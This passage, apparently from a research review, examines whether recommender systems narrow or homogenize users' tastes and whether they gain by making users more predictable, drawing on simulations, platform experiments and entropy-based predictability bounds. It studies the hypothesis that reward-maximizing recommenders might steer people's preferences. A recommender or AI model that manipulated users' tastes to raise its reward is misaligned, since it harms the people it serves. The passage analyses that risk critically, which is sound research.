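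*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that researchers can take a model of preference change from the literature or learn one from data. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) argues that researchers should base such models on experimental evidence from psychology and also check in simulation that they behave plausibly.

Carroll and colleagues trained a model of their simulated users on 7,500 interaction histories and used it to evaluate the long-horizon recommender. The model estimated engagement at 5.58, when the true figure was 7.49, and the value of the chosen items, judged by users' initial tastes, at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. It therefore greatly underestimated how far the recommender had moved users. One likely reason is that the histories came from feeds chosen largely at random, which would rarely have moved users so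 far from their initial tastes.

Simulators built from real platforms' records can also miss the differences between people that the strategy depends on. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) trained a recommender for long-term performance in KuaiSim, which simulates clicks, likes and other responses, as well as when users leave. Clicks varied little between simulated users, though likes varied more. A system that earned clicks in this simulator would therefore gain little by turning one kind of user into another, though this may not be true with real people.

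*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) compares recommenders by the total reward each earns over ten turns with a learned user simulator. The simulated users respond differently if the researchers change five-star ratings in their histories to one star. But a higher total reward could mean either that a recommender learned the users' tastes or that it changed them.

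Some recent studies use language models to play the users. In one of these, *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users scrolled through a service that recommended only action and horror films, and then rated 500 randomly selected films. They tended to rate those two genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and very different genres lower. This suggests that repeated exposure can shift the stated tastes of simulated users. However, *SimUSER* fixed the recommendations in advance, so no learning system could discover the effect. The language models may also have been trained on descriptions of the effect, in which case they could reproduce it without resembling people in other ways.

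Other papers study whether feeds become narrower. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models, giving each a persona and memory. It compares newer generative recommenders with traditional ones as each responds to the users' choices. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses similar simulated users because records from real platforms already reflect earlier recommendations. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) calls some earlier language-model simulations of narrowing feeds "limited in depth".

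To test Russell's claim with users simulated by a language model, researchers would have to train long-horizon and myopic recommenders on those users, and let the users choose freely from the whole catalogue before and after. They would also need to check the simulated changes in taste against experiments on real people, because a recommender might only be exploiting a quirk of the language model.

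## Do recommenders narrow what people consume?

In simulations, people's tastes narrow if researchers program them to. Studies of real purchases, listening and viewing have more mixed results. Recommendations based on past consumption often lead different people to consume more similar things, but their effect on the variety of one person's consumption depends on the algorithm and on what researchers compare it with. Nearly all of this work measures consumption, while Russell's argument is about preferences and how easy they are to predict.

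### What each kind of variety is worth to a predictor

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, represents each item's genre as a number. As before, narrowing lowers the variance within each person's consumption (intra-user diversity), and homogenization lowers the variance between people's averages (inter-user diversity).

If everyone consumes the same number of items, intra-user and inter-user diversity add up to the variance of all consumption. Without data on a new user, a system's best prediction is the overall average, and its expected squared error is that total variance. Once the system has learned the user's own average from their history, its expected error drops to the intra-user diversity. The history therefore reduces the expected error by exactly the inter-user diversity.

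| Population | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Error for a newcomer | Error for a known user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| People become more alike | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Each person becomes narrower | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Making users more alike helps a recommender predict only the people it barely knows. Narrowing what each person consumes helps it predict known users and newcomers equally. A platform whose visitors are mostly regulars would therefore gain little from making them alike, and Russell's argument applies to it mainly as an argument about narrowing.

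Anwar and his co-authors define the strength of a filter bubble as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. In the table, this ratio starts at 1.5, falls to 0.5 when people become more alike, and rises to 6 when each person's consumption narrows. A filter bubble can therefore weaken by this definition without anyone's consumption broadening.

### The early studies

Early researchers mostly asked whether recommendations concentrate sales on a few popular products. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* describes a simulation by Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) that represented consumers and items as points on a two-dimensional map. In it, collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers chose, made total sales less diverse. In a later simulation, Chaney and colleagues found that users became more alike. These results concern the whole market and the similarity between users,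 so they don't settle whether each person's consumption narrows.

Nguyen and colleagues (2014) studied individual users' records from the film site MovieLens. The range of films the site recommended to a user narrowed slightly over time, but it narrowed less for users who watched what the site recommended. Users chose whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with.

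A field experiment avoids that problem by assigning people at random. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by David Holtz and colleagues, reports one on Spotify that varied the "Podcasts to try" shelf near the top of the app's home screen. One group saw podcasts chosen to fit their music listening, and the other saw podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalization raised podcast streams by about 29%. It lowered the diversity of the average person's podcast listening by about 12% but raised the diversity of all listening taken together by about 6%. People's listening became narrower on average but differed more from person to person, as when half of a site's readers settle on news and the other half on sport.

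This experiment is the most direct field evidence for narrowing, but both groups received recommendations. A list of generally popular podcasts ignores a person's tastes, so it is likely to cover more subjects than a list fitted to those tastes. The experiment shows that the fitted list led to narrower listening than the general one, but not whether either list made listening narrower than it would have been if people had found podcasts themselves.

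### More alike, but hardly narrower

Anwar and his co-authors simulated 1,000 users over 100 rounds, with and without recommendations. The catalogue starts with 10 items and grows by five each round. In every round, each user consumes one item they have not had before. Their enjoyment equals the item's quality minus the distance between its genre and their favourite genre. Users see only rough estimates of quality and genre, so they also rely on whatever the recommender tells them.

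Three of the recommenders use past consumption. One shows how many people have consumed each item, another gives more weight to people with similar histories, and the third shows both numbers. All three greatly reduced the differences between users' consumption (inter-user diversity) and had little effect on the variety within each user's consumption (intra-user diversity).

The cause is a feedback loop. More users have mainstream tastes than unusual ones, so items in mainstream genres collect higher counts, which attract everyone else. The average effect on intra-user diversity was small because it combined two opposite changes. Users with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range of items, while users with unusual tastes consumed a broader range because the counts led them to items outside their usual genres. The newcomers became easier to predict, the mainstream regulars somewhat easier,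 and the unusual regulars harder.

A small change to the recommender alters this result. When it compared each item's count only with the counts of other items in the same genre, users consumed the favourites of every genre, so each user's consumption became more varied but also more like other users'. Another version, which promoted high-quality items in unusual genres, increased both the variety within each user's consumption and the differences between users.

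### One simulation framework, two conclusions

Two recent simulations by the same group start from real purchase and listening records and seem to reach opposite conclusions about individuals. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. They trained recommenders on the first six months of records, then simulated two more years, retraining every month. For each purchase, a simulated customer chose from 20 recommended categories with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose without the recommender.

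Barlacchi and colleagues measure how evenly each customer's purchases are spread across categories using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a customer buys every category in their purchase history equally often and approaches 1 when a single category dominates a long list. Raising the adoption rate from 0 to 1 lowered the average customer's Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. They interpret this as an increase in individual diversity. The drop came almost entirely from medium and heavy buyers, while the coefficient for light buyers hardly changed.

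Whether customers became more alike depended on the algorithm. With LightGCN, the average overlap between two customers' purchases rose by 110%, while with NeuMF it fell by up to 33%. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, whereas NeuMF increased purchases across the whole range. NeuMF was also the most accurate algorithm when the researchers tested them before the simulation, so in this case better prediction did not make customers more alike.

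The Gini coefficient is a doubtful measure of variety here because it covers only the categories a customer has bought. A customer who buys coffee ten times and tea ten times has a coefficient of 0, while one who buys coffee 11 times and nine other things once each has a coefficient of 0.45. The first customer therefore counts as more diverse, despite buying only two things. Customers who spread their purchases evenly over LightGCN's list of 20 would also score as diverse, however short the list is compared with the catalogue.

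A follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), tested eight recommenders in simulations based on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. At the end of the two simulated years, individual consumption was again more even when adoption was higher, slightly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But within each simulation, individual consumption became less even month after month, whatever the adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the gain in individual diversity illusory and conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

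That conclusion goes too far as a claim about recommenders. Consumption also became less even at an adoption rate of 0, where customers never take a recommendation. The model of unaided choice could produce this trend by itself, since 40% of the options it offers are generally popular items and another 40% come from the customer's own history. The measure may also contribute, because if the Gini coefficient is calculated over a person's whole history, it can rise while the person's habits stay the same. For example, someone who buys three products in fixed proportions of 60%, 30% and 10% has a coefficient of 0 after buying each of them once, and 0.33 after ten purchases in those proportions.

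Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates at the same date. In that comparison, consumption tends to be more even at higher adoption, as in the 2025 study. On Last.fm, though, some of the extra evenness came from listeners dividing their time differently among artists they already played, without exploring new ones.

*Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) shows how much the comparison matters. It measures how varied simulated readers' interests are by their entropy across news categories, and this entropy starts at 3.63.

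| Recommender | Entropy at the end | Change over time | Difference from no recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | −2.13 | 0 |
| Content-based (recommends articles similar to past ones) | 1.21 | −2.42 | −0.29 |
| Collaborative filtering | 2.80 | −0.83 | +1.30 |

Every reader's interests narrowed over time. They narrowed a little more with content-based recommendations than with no recommender, and much less with collaborative filtering.

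### What the studies compare

The conflicting findings about individuals largely come from different baselines.

| Study | Comparison | Variety within one person | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* | Personalized podcasts with popular ones | Falls | Grow |
| *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* | Recommendations based on past consumption with none | Hardly changes | Shrink |
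| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 | Following every recommendation with following none | Rises, measured by evenness | Shrink or grow, depending on the algorithm |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 | Later months with earlier ones | Falls, measured by evenness | Shrink on Amazon, hardly change on Last.fm |

A recommender can expose people to less variety than a general list would, but more than they would find by habit. On Spotify, the alternative to personalization was a general list, which exposes people to subjects they would not have picked. In the Amazon simulations, customers without a recommender chose mostly among bestsellers and past purchases, so even a mediocre recommender could add something new.

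The effect also depends on the type of data. In the 2026 study, three algorithms more than doubled the overlap between Amazon customers, but no algorithm raised the overlap between Last.fm users by more than about 15%. The Last.fm data had over six times as many artists as the Amazon data had products, so listeners' histories overlapped less to begin with.

Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 studies and found that researchers used the same term for different outcomes and also gave a single outcome several names. They classify diversity separately for individuals, items (how varied an item's buyers are) and the whole system.

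### Recent evidence from Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent field experiment, which studied Netflix's recommender as a whole using 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received every improvement Netflix released during the period. All the authors worked at Netflix.

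The improvements increased total viewing and the share of plays that came from recommendations. They also shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system recommends a hit whenever it cannot predict what a person would like best.

Suppose that, out of 100 viewers, 50 would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular title and 20 an obscure one. If the recommender identifies half of the 30 and a tenth of the 20, and shows everyone else the hit, then 83 people see the hit, 15 the moderately popular title and 2 the obscure one. If an upgrade raises those shares to 80% and 20%, the numbers become 72, 24 and 4. The recommendations become more varied across viewers even though nobody's taste has changed.

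In this model, a recommender treats people alike because it lacks data about them, so a company can reduce homogenization by learning more about them. This weakens the case that better recommenders will make people more alike. The model provides little evidence about whether each person's consumption narrows, since each viewer picks at most one title and the predictions concern titles, total viewing and how well recommendations match tastes. If each person watched only one genre, but the genre differed from person to person, viewing would still be spread over many titles.

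*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) compares Netflix's recommender with hypothetical replacements, using a statistical model of viewers' choices validated against a randomized experiment. Replacing the recommender with random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase the diversity of overall consumption. The current system also produces much more diverse consumption than a list of popular titles or matrix factorization, the method Netflix used ten years earlier. Older simulations that used simple algorithms may therefore overstate how much modern recommenders concentrate viewing.

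Pappalardo and colleagues point out that experiments on live platforms never isolate the control group, because the choices of people in the treatment group affect it indirectly. If new recommendations make a series popular among treated subscribers, the old recommender may start to promote it to the control group too. The measured difference between the groups would then understate the full effect, and adding more users to the experiment would not fix this.

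### Narrow consumption with unchanged preferences

People choose from what a platform shows them, so a recommender can narrow what they consume without changing their preferences. Suppose someone likes news and sport equally and clicks on both at the same rate, but 90% of the items in their feed are news. Then 90% of their clicks will be on news. If news is scored as 0 and sport as 1, the variance of their consumption is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an even feed. Switching to a balanced feed would restore the variety at once.

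The simulation by Anwar and his co-authors demonstrates the point on a larger scale. Each user's favourite genre stays fixed throughout, so every change in diversity is a change in consumption alone. Users who learned the true genre of each item consumed a narrower range and grew further apart than users without recommendations, because they became better at finding what they already liked.

An experiment on a large short-video platform provides evidence of the reverse case, in which a feed hides a taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign of videos in which celebrities told users to go to bed. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign.

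Luo and colleagues argue that many users already liked celebrity videos but had rarely seen any. The recommender had underestimated this taste, so it showed few such videos and received few clicks that could have corrected the estimate. The campaign ended this cycle, and the recommender afterwards showed more related content. If they are right, a researcher who inferred preferences from the earlier records would have missed the taste, and comparing records from before and after the campaign would have led to the wrong conclusion that preferences had changed.

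The experiment randomized who saw the campaign, but not whether the recommender learned from their responses. The evidence on which users responded and how their feeds changed supports the discovery account, but it doesn't rule out that some users acquired a taste for celebrity videos by watching them.

Researchers can measure preferences more directly by letting people choose from everything on offer. In an experiment in *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), participants could see all 150 options, in random order for some and in an order personalized by ChatGPT for others. The order made no significant difference to the diversity of their choices. This fits the idea that recommenders narrow consumption mainly by leaving things out. But the experiment measured choices made under each ordering, and tastes might take months of exposure to change.

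In the Spotify experiment, personalized recommendations also affected listening in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. This could be because people's tastes changed, or because they found a podcast on the shelf and later returned to it through their library, with the same tastes as before.

### Variety and predictability

Even a real narrowing of preferences would not show that a person had become more predictable. Suppose one listener plays jazz, rock, folk and classical music in strict rotation, and another tosses a coin between jazz and rock. If the genres are numbered 0 to 3 in that order, the first listener's choices have a variance of 1.25, five times the second's 0.25. Yet the first listener is perfectly predictable, while no system can guess the second's next genre more than half the time. A recommender that persuaded the first listener to behave like the second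 would narrow their listening and make it much harder to predict.

Entropy can capture this difference if the calculation accounts for order. Measured in bits, entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the next item. Counting only how often each genre appears gives 2 bits for the listener who rotates genres and 1 bit for the coin-tosser. When the calculation also includes what each listener played before, the rotating listener's entropy drops to 0 and the coin-tosser's stays at 1.

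Researchers rarely know the true probabilities, so they estimate the entropy from the record itself. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes a common method based on file compression. At each point in the record, the method finds the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier. In a repetitive record these sequences are long, which gives a low entropy estimate.

Fano's inequality turns the entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Let p be the probability of the likeliest next item and C the number of candidates. For a given p, entropy is highest when the other C − 1 items share the remaining probability equally, so the entropy S of the next choice satisfies

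S ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(C − 1).

Replacing the inequality with an equals sign and solving for p gives the highest accuracy consistent with the entropy. This method gave a ceiling of 93% for the movements of mobile phone users and about 85% on average for the web browsing of 2,148 people in Germany.

### The candidate problem

The ceiling depends on C, and the right value of C for a recommender isn't obvious. If a listener picks at random each time from four favourite songs, the entropy is 2 bits and the best possible accuracy is 25%.

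| Candidates counted | Fano ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

With a catalogue of a million songs, the method gives a ceiling of 92% for a listener whose next song nobody can guess more than 25% of the time. The ceiling is valid, since 25% is below 92%, but it is useless as an estimate. It would also rise if the service added songs that this listener never plays.

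Researchers have suggested several ways to choose C. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) describes setting it to the number of distinct items a user has clicked or bought. That number grows as a person explores, so if two people have the same entropy, the more adventurous one gets a higher ceiling. Another proposal is to lengthen the list of recommendations until extra items stop improving its accuracy, and to use that length as C.

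*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* avoids the choice by using a lower bound. The best possible accuracy is always at least 2 to the power of −S, with S in bits. For the listener with four favourites, this correctly gives 25%, however large the catalogue is. The researchers also tested artificial users whose true predictability they held constant. Fano estimates rose as the catalogue grew, while the new estimate stayed roughly level. The new estimate also ranked 11 real datasets in nearly the same order as the best algorithm's accuracy on each (a rank correlation of 0.914, against 0.864 for the Fano ceiling).

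Entropy can still fall when purchases become harder to predict. Suppose one customer buys coffee and tea equally often, and another buys coffee 11 times in 20 and nine other things once each, both in random order. Their entropies are 1 bit and 2.4 bits. With ten candidates, the Fano ceilings are 86% and 55%, and the lower bounds are 50% and 19%. By both measures, the coffee-and-tea customer is more predictable, but the best guess is right 50% of the time for that customer and 55% for the other. A recommender that turned the second customer into the first would lower entropy and make the next purchase slightly harder to guess.

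### Whether anyone has measured the change

No published study appears to have measured how a recommender changes the entropy of people's choices, taking into account the order they make them in, or the resulting limit on how accurately those choices can be predicted. The 2018 news simulation comes closest, but its entropy measures how simulated interests are spread across categories and ignores reading order.

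Researchers have tracked predictability over time for other reasons. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes work by Bezbochina and colleagues, who repeatedly measured how well models could predict customers' behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic. Predictions became less accurate overall. The most predictable customers soon returned to their earlier level, while the least predictable stayed unstable for much longer. A person's predictability can therefore change measurably, but researchers would need a randomized comparison to attribute the change to a recommender.

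A platform can't tell from its model's accuracy alone whether its users have become more predictable, because accuracy can change while people stay the same. Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users with fixed preferences and 200 items. When the recommender always showed the item it expected a user to like most, it learned from a skewed sample and its recommendations became unreliable. Showing random items some of the time made the model more accurate. A company that saw its model's accuracy fall after narrowing its recommendations could wrongly conclude that its users had become more erratic.

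A direct test would randomly assign people to different recommenders for months, then let both groups choose freely from the same catalogue. The researchers would need records of equal length, since the compression method is reliable only for long ones, and would have to divide items into the same categories for everyone. The ceiling on predictability also depends heavily on what the record lists. In the German browsing data, it was 80 to 90% for records of the site each person spent most time on in each period, and 60 to 80% for records of only the order of visits. Researchers could also report how often the best available model correctly guesses the next free choice, to catch cases like the coffee drinkers, where entropy and accuracy move in opposite directions.

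## Do real platforms and AI assistants gain from narrower users?

A platform profits from narrowing its users' tastes only if they stay, keep clicking and are easy to change. Evidence from large platforms mostly suggests that narrowing does not help them. People with varied tastes tend to stay longer, and several companies have increased use by helping people find new interests. The systems companies have publicly described also optimize over much shorter periods than a change of taste would probably take.

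### Three doubts about the claim

Even if Russell's argument holds in principle, it may not describe any recommender in use. Changing what people want is hard, and any gain in predictability might be lost in the noise of everyday behaviour or be tiny compared with the gain from serving present tastes better. Some people whose wants appear to change may also have only learned something new, as in the earlier case of someone who discovers a video channel.

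Listening records give some support to the idea that tastes are hard to shift. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) scored premium subscribers by how similar the songs they played were to one another. They ranked each listener against others who played about as much music. The correlation between ranks was 0.72 one month apart and 0.56 a year apart. Anderson and colleagues conclude that variety is a stable trait. But ranks would also stay the same if everyone's listening narrowed together, so this result can't rule out a general narrowing.

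A small change can also be enough. If the reader of news and sport moves from even odds to 55 to 45 in favour of news, the site gains 0.04 clicks per visit. That gain is too small to see in one reader's record, but a company that compared steered readers with others would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level with about 2,450 independent visits in each group. Detecting a gain of 0.001 clicks would take about 3.9 million visits per group, which a large platform can collect easily. Noise therefore doesn't prevent a company from detecting the gain if it runs the right comparison, but it is a serious obstacle for a learning system that has only ordinary records and must work out which of thousands of earlier recommendations produced the gain.

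A system gains more from serving users' present tastes than from steering them until it has learned most of what it can from its records. After that, steering becomes relatively more attractive. Netflix does not seem to have reached that point, since two months of ordinary improvements to its recommender increased viewing in the experiment by Aridor and colleagues.

The point about new channels is correct, but the reward is the same whether viewers click because they learned about the channel or because their tastes changed. A researcher could separate these two causes by telling a comparison group about the channel in some other way, such as a single notice. If those people became equally predictable, discovery would explain the effect. A change of taste should also still affect what people choose after the channel stops publishing.

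### When a narrow taste wears out

The original calculation assumed that a reader who wants only news will click on it nine times in ten forever. Psychological research suggests this is too optimistic. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of repeated music listening, describes a meta-analysis by Bornstein of more than 20 years of experiments on repeated exposure. People's liking for something rises over the first exposures and then falls. One explanation is that familiarity increases liking, while tedium eventually reduces it.

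Suppose the reader's click rate on news starts at 0.9 after the change and then falls toward a lower final rate, with each visit closing a fifth of the remaining gap. Without the change, the site would have earned 0.5 clicks a visit. As before, the site loses 2 clicks by making the change.

| Final click rate | Value of the change at g = 0.9 | Value at g = 0.99 | Covers the cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
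| 0.9 (no boredom) | 3.6 | 39.6 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 20.8 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 11.3 | Only at g = 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | −7.5 | No |

If the rate ends at 0.5 or below, narrowing the reader loses more clicks than it gains at every discount factor. In the bottom row, planning further ahead makes narrowing less worthwhile, which reverses the usual effect. If narrowing required no initial sacrifice of clicks, a system with a discount factor of 0.9 would still gain 0.7 clicks by doing it, because it gives little weight to the later years, when the reader is bored. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 would lose 7.5 clicks.

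A site can delay boredom by varying the news stories it shows, so how soon a narrowed reader gets bored depends largely on how broad their remaining taste is. The site can also stop showing a topic for a while. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) represents boredom as a quantity that jumps each time the system shows an item and then changes over time. If boredom fades during the break, the site can show a reader with two interests the other topic in the meantime. It can't do this well with the narrowed reader, who clicks on sport only one time in ten.

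Boredom therefore gives a recommender a reason to preserve variety, but not unpredictability. The site's ideal reader would alternate strictly between wanting news and wanting sport, because they would never have a long run of either and their next choice would always be predictable.

*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) shows the trade-off between immediate reward and longer sessions. Its system uses a language model to choose varied categories and reinforcement learning to pick items within them. The paper tested it on simulated users built from two sets of short-video records, with sessions capped at 20 rounds. On one set, sessions averaged 17.2 rounds, compared with 14.4 for the next best method.

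On the other set, the planned variety earned less per round but more in total:

| Method | Rounds | Reward per round | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned variety | 16.4 | 0.64 | 10.5 |
| TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method | 11.0 | 0.80 | 8.8 |

Xia and colleagues programmed their simulated users to leave sooner when consecutive lists repeated a category, so variety was certain to lengthen sessions. The simulation cannot show how quickly real people get bored. But several standard methods for maximizing long-run reward missed much of the available gain in it, even though the benefit of variety arrived within 20 rounds.

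### Do people with varied tastes stay longer?

A site earns less from each visit when users are bored, and it loses all their future visits when they leave. Anderson and colleagues checked whether tens of millions of Spotify premium subscribers who were active in July 2018 were still active a year later. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and those with the broadest left at a rate 5 points above it. Among highly active subscribers, the rate was 3 points above average for narrow listeners and 7 points below it for broad ones.

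Broad listeners on the free service were also more likely to start paying. Among the most active users, the broadest listeners became subscribers at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points above for the narrowest.

Gaps like these could matter more than any gain from better prediction. Suppose 10% of broad listeners and 20% of narrow ones cancel each year. A broad listener then pays for ten years on average and a narrow one for five. A subscription service earns the same fee however many songs it predicts correctly, so narrowing would have to benefit it greatly in some other way to make up for the five lost years of fees.

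These figures are correlations, however. Anderson and colleagues compared people who played similar amounts of music, but they point out that enthusiasm for music may lead people both to listen more widely and to stay subscribed. In that case, broadening someone's taste would not make them more likely to stay. People who are losing interest in the service might also fall back on a few favourites before they leave.

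One result in the same study favours narrow listeners. For a week, Spotify randomly varied how it ordered songs in seven decade-themed playlists for 540,000 users of its free service. Ordering songs by their similarity to a person's past listening, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26% among narrow listeners and 10% among broad ones. Skips rose by 3% among narrow listeners and 5% among broad ones.

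Personal recommendations thus help more with narrow listeners, as Russell's argument would predict. But the percentages compare two ways of ordering songs for the same kind of listener, so they don't show which kind plays more. If narrow listeners went from 4 songs to 5 and broad ones from 5 to 5.5, the broad ones would have the smaller increase but still play more. Spotify also did not assign people to be narrow or broad, so the experiment cannot show what Spotify would gain by turning one kind of listener into the other.

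The effect of departures also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose a changeable reader averages 0.5 clicks per visit and has a 2% chance of leaving for good before each later visit, while a narrowed reader averages 0.9 clicks and has a 5% chance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the narrowed reader's future visits are worth 5.3 clicks and the changeable reader's are worth 3.7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changeable reader's are worth more, at 16.3 clicks compared with 14.2. Planning further ahead allows a system to invest in narrowing users, but it also increases the future reward the system counts as lost when a user leaves.

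### What happened when platforms broadened people's interests

Experiments that introduce people to new subjects avoid the problem of correlation. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative one, which Google ran on a reinforcement learning recommender for a platform with billions of users. The experiment quadrupled the credit for a recommendation if the user enjoyed it and had not interacted with its topic in the previous seven days.

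Over six weeks, this bonus increased the company's main measure of enjoyment and the number of days people returned. Users also engaged with more topics each week and spread their attention more evenly among them, and the gap with the control group kept growing. In a further experiment, the system also received a marker for past items that were surprising and enjoyable. Compared with the bonus alone, this version turned more casual users (active one to four days in two weeks) into core users.

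Variety alone did not produce these gains. Chen and colleagues also tested a system that got extra reward just for spreading its recommendations widely. In tests on past records, its recommendations were about as diverse as those of the system with the bonus, but it was less accurate and discovered fewer new interests. It did not significantly improve enjoyment.

Facebook and Pinterest report smaller gains of the same kind. *PIE* (2023) describes a four-week test on Facebook Watch that introduced videos outside users' known interests. Strong connections between viewers and creators rose by 3.5%, which includes both the effect of the new videos and the effect of what the system learned from people's responses. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues doubled the training weight of images that people engaged with outside their established interests. Saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%, time spent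 by 0.15%, and the share of weekly users engaging with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%.

Pinterest's earlier analysis of its records suggests why the kind of variety matters. The company looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in use among people who rarely visited. People who engaged deeply with several categories were more likely to show this increase, while those who engaged lightly with many were less likely to, once the analysis accounted for how much they had seen.

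Some of the benefit of exploration may have little to do with individual tastes. When a system tries out unfamiliar items, it finds good ones that it can then show to everybody. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), at Google, tried to measure exploration's long-term value through these additions to the stock of content. They report that ordinary experiments on exploration often show no benefit, or even a loss. One likely reason is that the control group can watch the newly discovered items too, which hides the gain.

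These experiments show that platforms with already personalized feeds can profit by broadening what people consume. They don't show that making people more predictable would lose money, because people with varied tastes can still be predictable. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the part of Russell's argument about narrowing than against the incentive to reduce uncertainty.

### How far ahead do deployed systems plan?

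In 2018 Facebook researchers described using deep Q-learning, a method that can take later rewards into account, to adjust the notifications people receive. The choice of method suggests at least some planning, though a system that considered only immediate rewards might have done as well. Such a system could learn to change people's preferences only if its inputs contained some information about those preferences.

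The Google recommender in the 2021 experiments is a clearer case. Its training objective adds up the reward from each recommendation and from everything the user does afterwards in the recorded history, discounting later rewards. Chen and colleagues do not give the discount factor, so its effective horizon is unknown. A separate system ranks its suggestions before people see them, which further weakens the link between what it has learned and what people see.

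This system was already maximizing future reward, but it didn't help people find enough new interests to raise return visits until the engineers added a bonus. If such systems reliably discovered every way of changing people's behavior that increases reward, the bonus should have added little. The company's measures of enjoyment and return visits may not match the reward the system was trained on, so training may not have pushed the system to improve them. Even so, the result makes it less likely that the same kind of training would produce a subtler strategy of making people more predictable.

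Pinterest's 2026 system gives little credit to slow shifts in taste because it learns from signals that arrive sooner than retention. Wang and colleagues use ordinary prediction models instead of reinforcement learning, which they say needs huge amounts of data and has to choose among an enormous number of possible items. One model, for example, predicts whether a recommendation will lead to further saves, and the system adds that prediction to the item's score.

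The company's engineers look further ahead. They set the weight of each prediction to improve measures of retention while keeping immediate engagement steady, and they test new versions for three to four weeks. Choosing between versions this way can favour those that slowly change users, even if no version was trained to do so. Selection had a similar effect in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

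In one published case, Pinterest added a penalty for images that people opened and left within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but engineers measured for longer and found that engagement and retention were falling among less active users. They shortened the threshold to half a second for those users, and the trend turned positive. Choosing changes by their results over weeks can therefore weed out harmful changes or favor them, depending on whether the harm makes people leave.

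### Watching differently without thinking differently

Russell's most alarming example is political. It depends on two separate claims, that recommenders can move people toward extreme views and that people with extreme views are easier to predict.

The best recent experiments on the first claim use a copy of YouTube's interface. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies of 8,883 people, on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the studies, people watched up to five videos and chose each new one from a list of four. Some people's lists had two videos from each side, while for others three of the four videos took the same side as the last one watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

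The slanted lists changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the liberal share of chosen videos was 12 percentage points lower with slanted lists than with balanced ones, about the difference random choice would produce. Among liberals, the liberal share was 6 points higher.

Policy opinions hardly changed. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero on a scale from 0 to 1, although the studies were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions came from the third study, where slanted lists made opinions more conservative, by 0.03 points among conservatives and 0.05 points among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

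Slanted lists did not reliably keep people watching. In one study, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when given slanted lists. In another, moderates who began with a conservative video stayed 4.9 minutes less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sample leaned liberal, so a run of conservative videos may have put some of these moderates off. A platform that narrowed people's feeds in the wrong direction could lose viewing time immediately.

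These experiments rule out large, quick effects on most people for two political issues. Liu and colleagues stress that months of exposure could still have an effect, as could exposure on a small vulnerable group. The experiments also measure opinions about policy, while a recommender's reward depends on what people want to watch. Someone could develop a lasting taste for angry videos about gun control without changing their opinion on gun policy.

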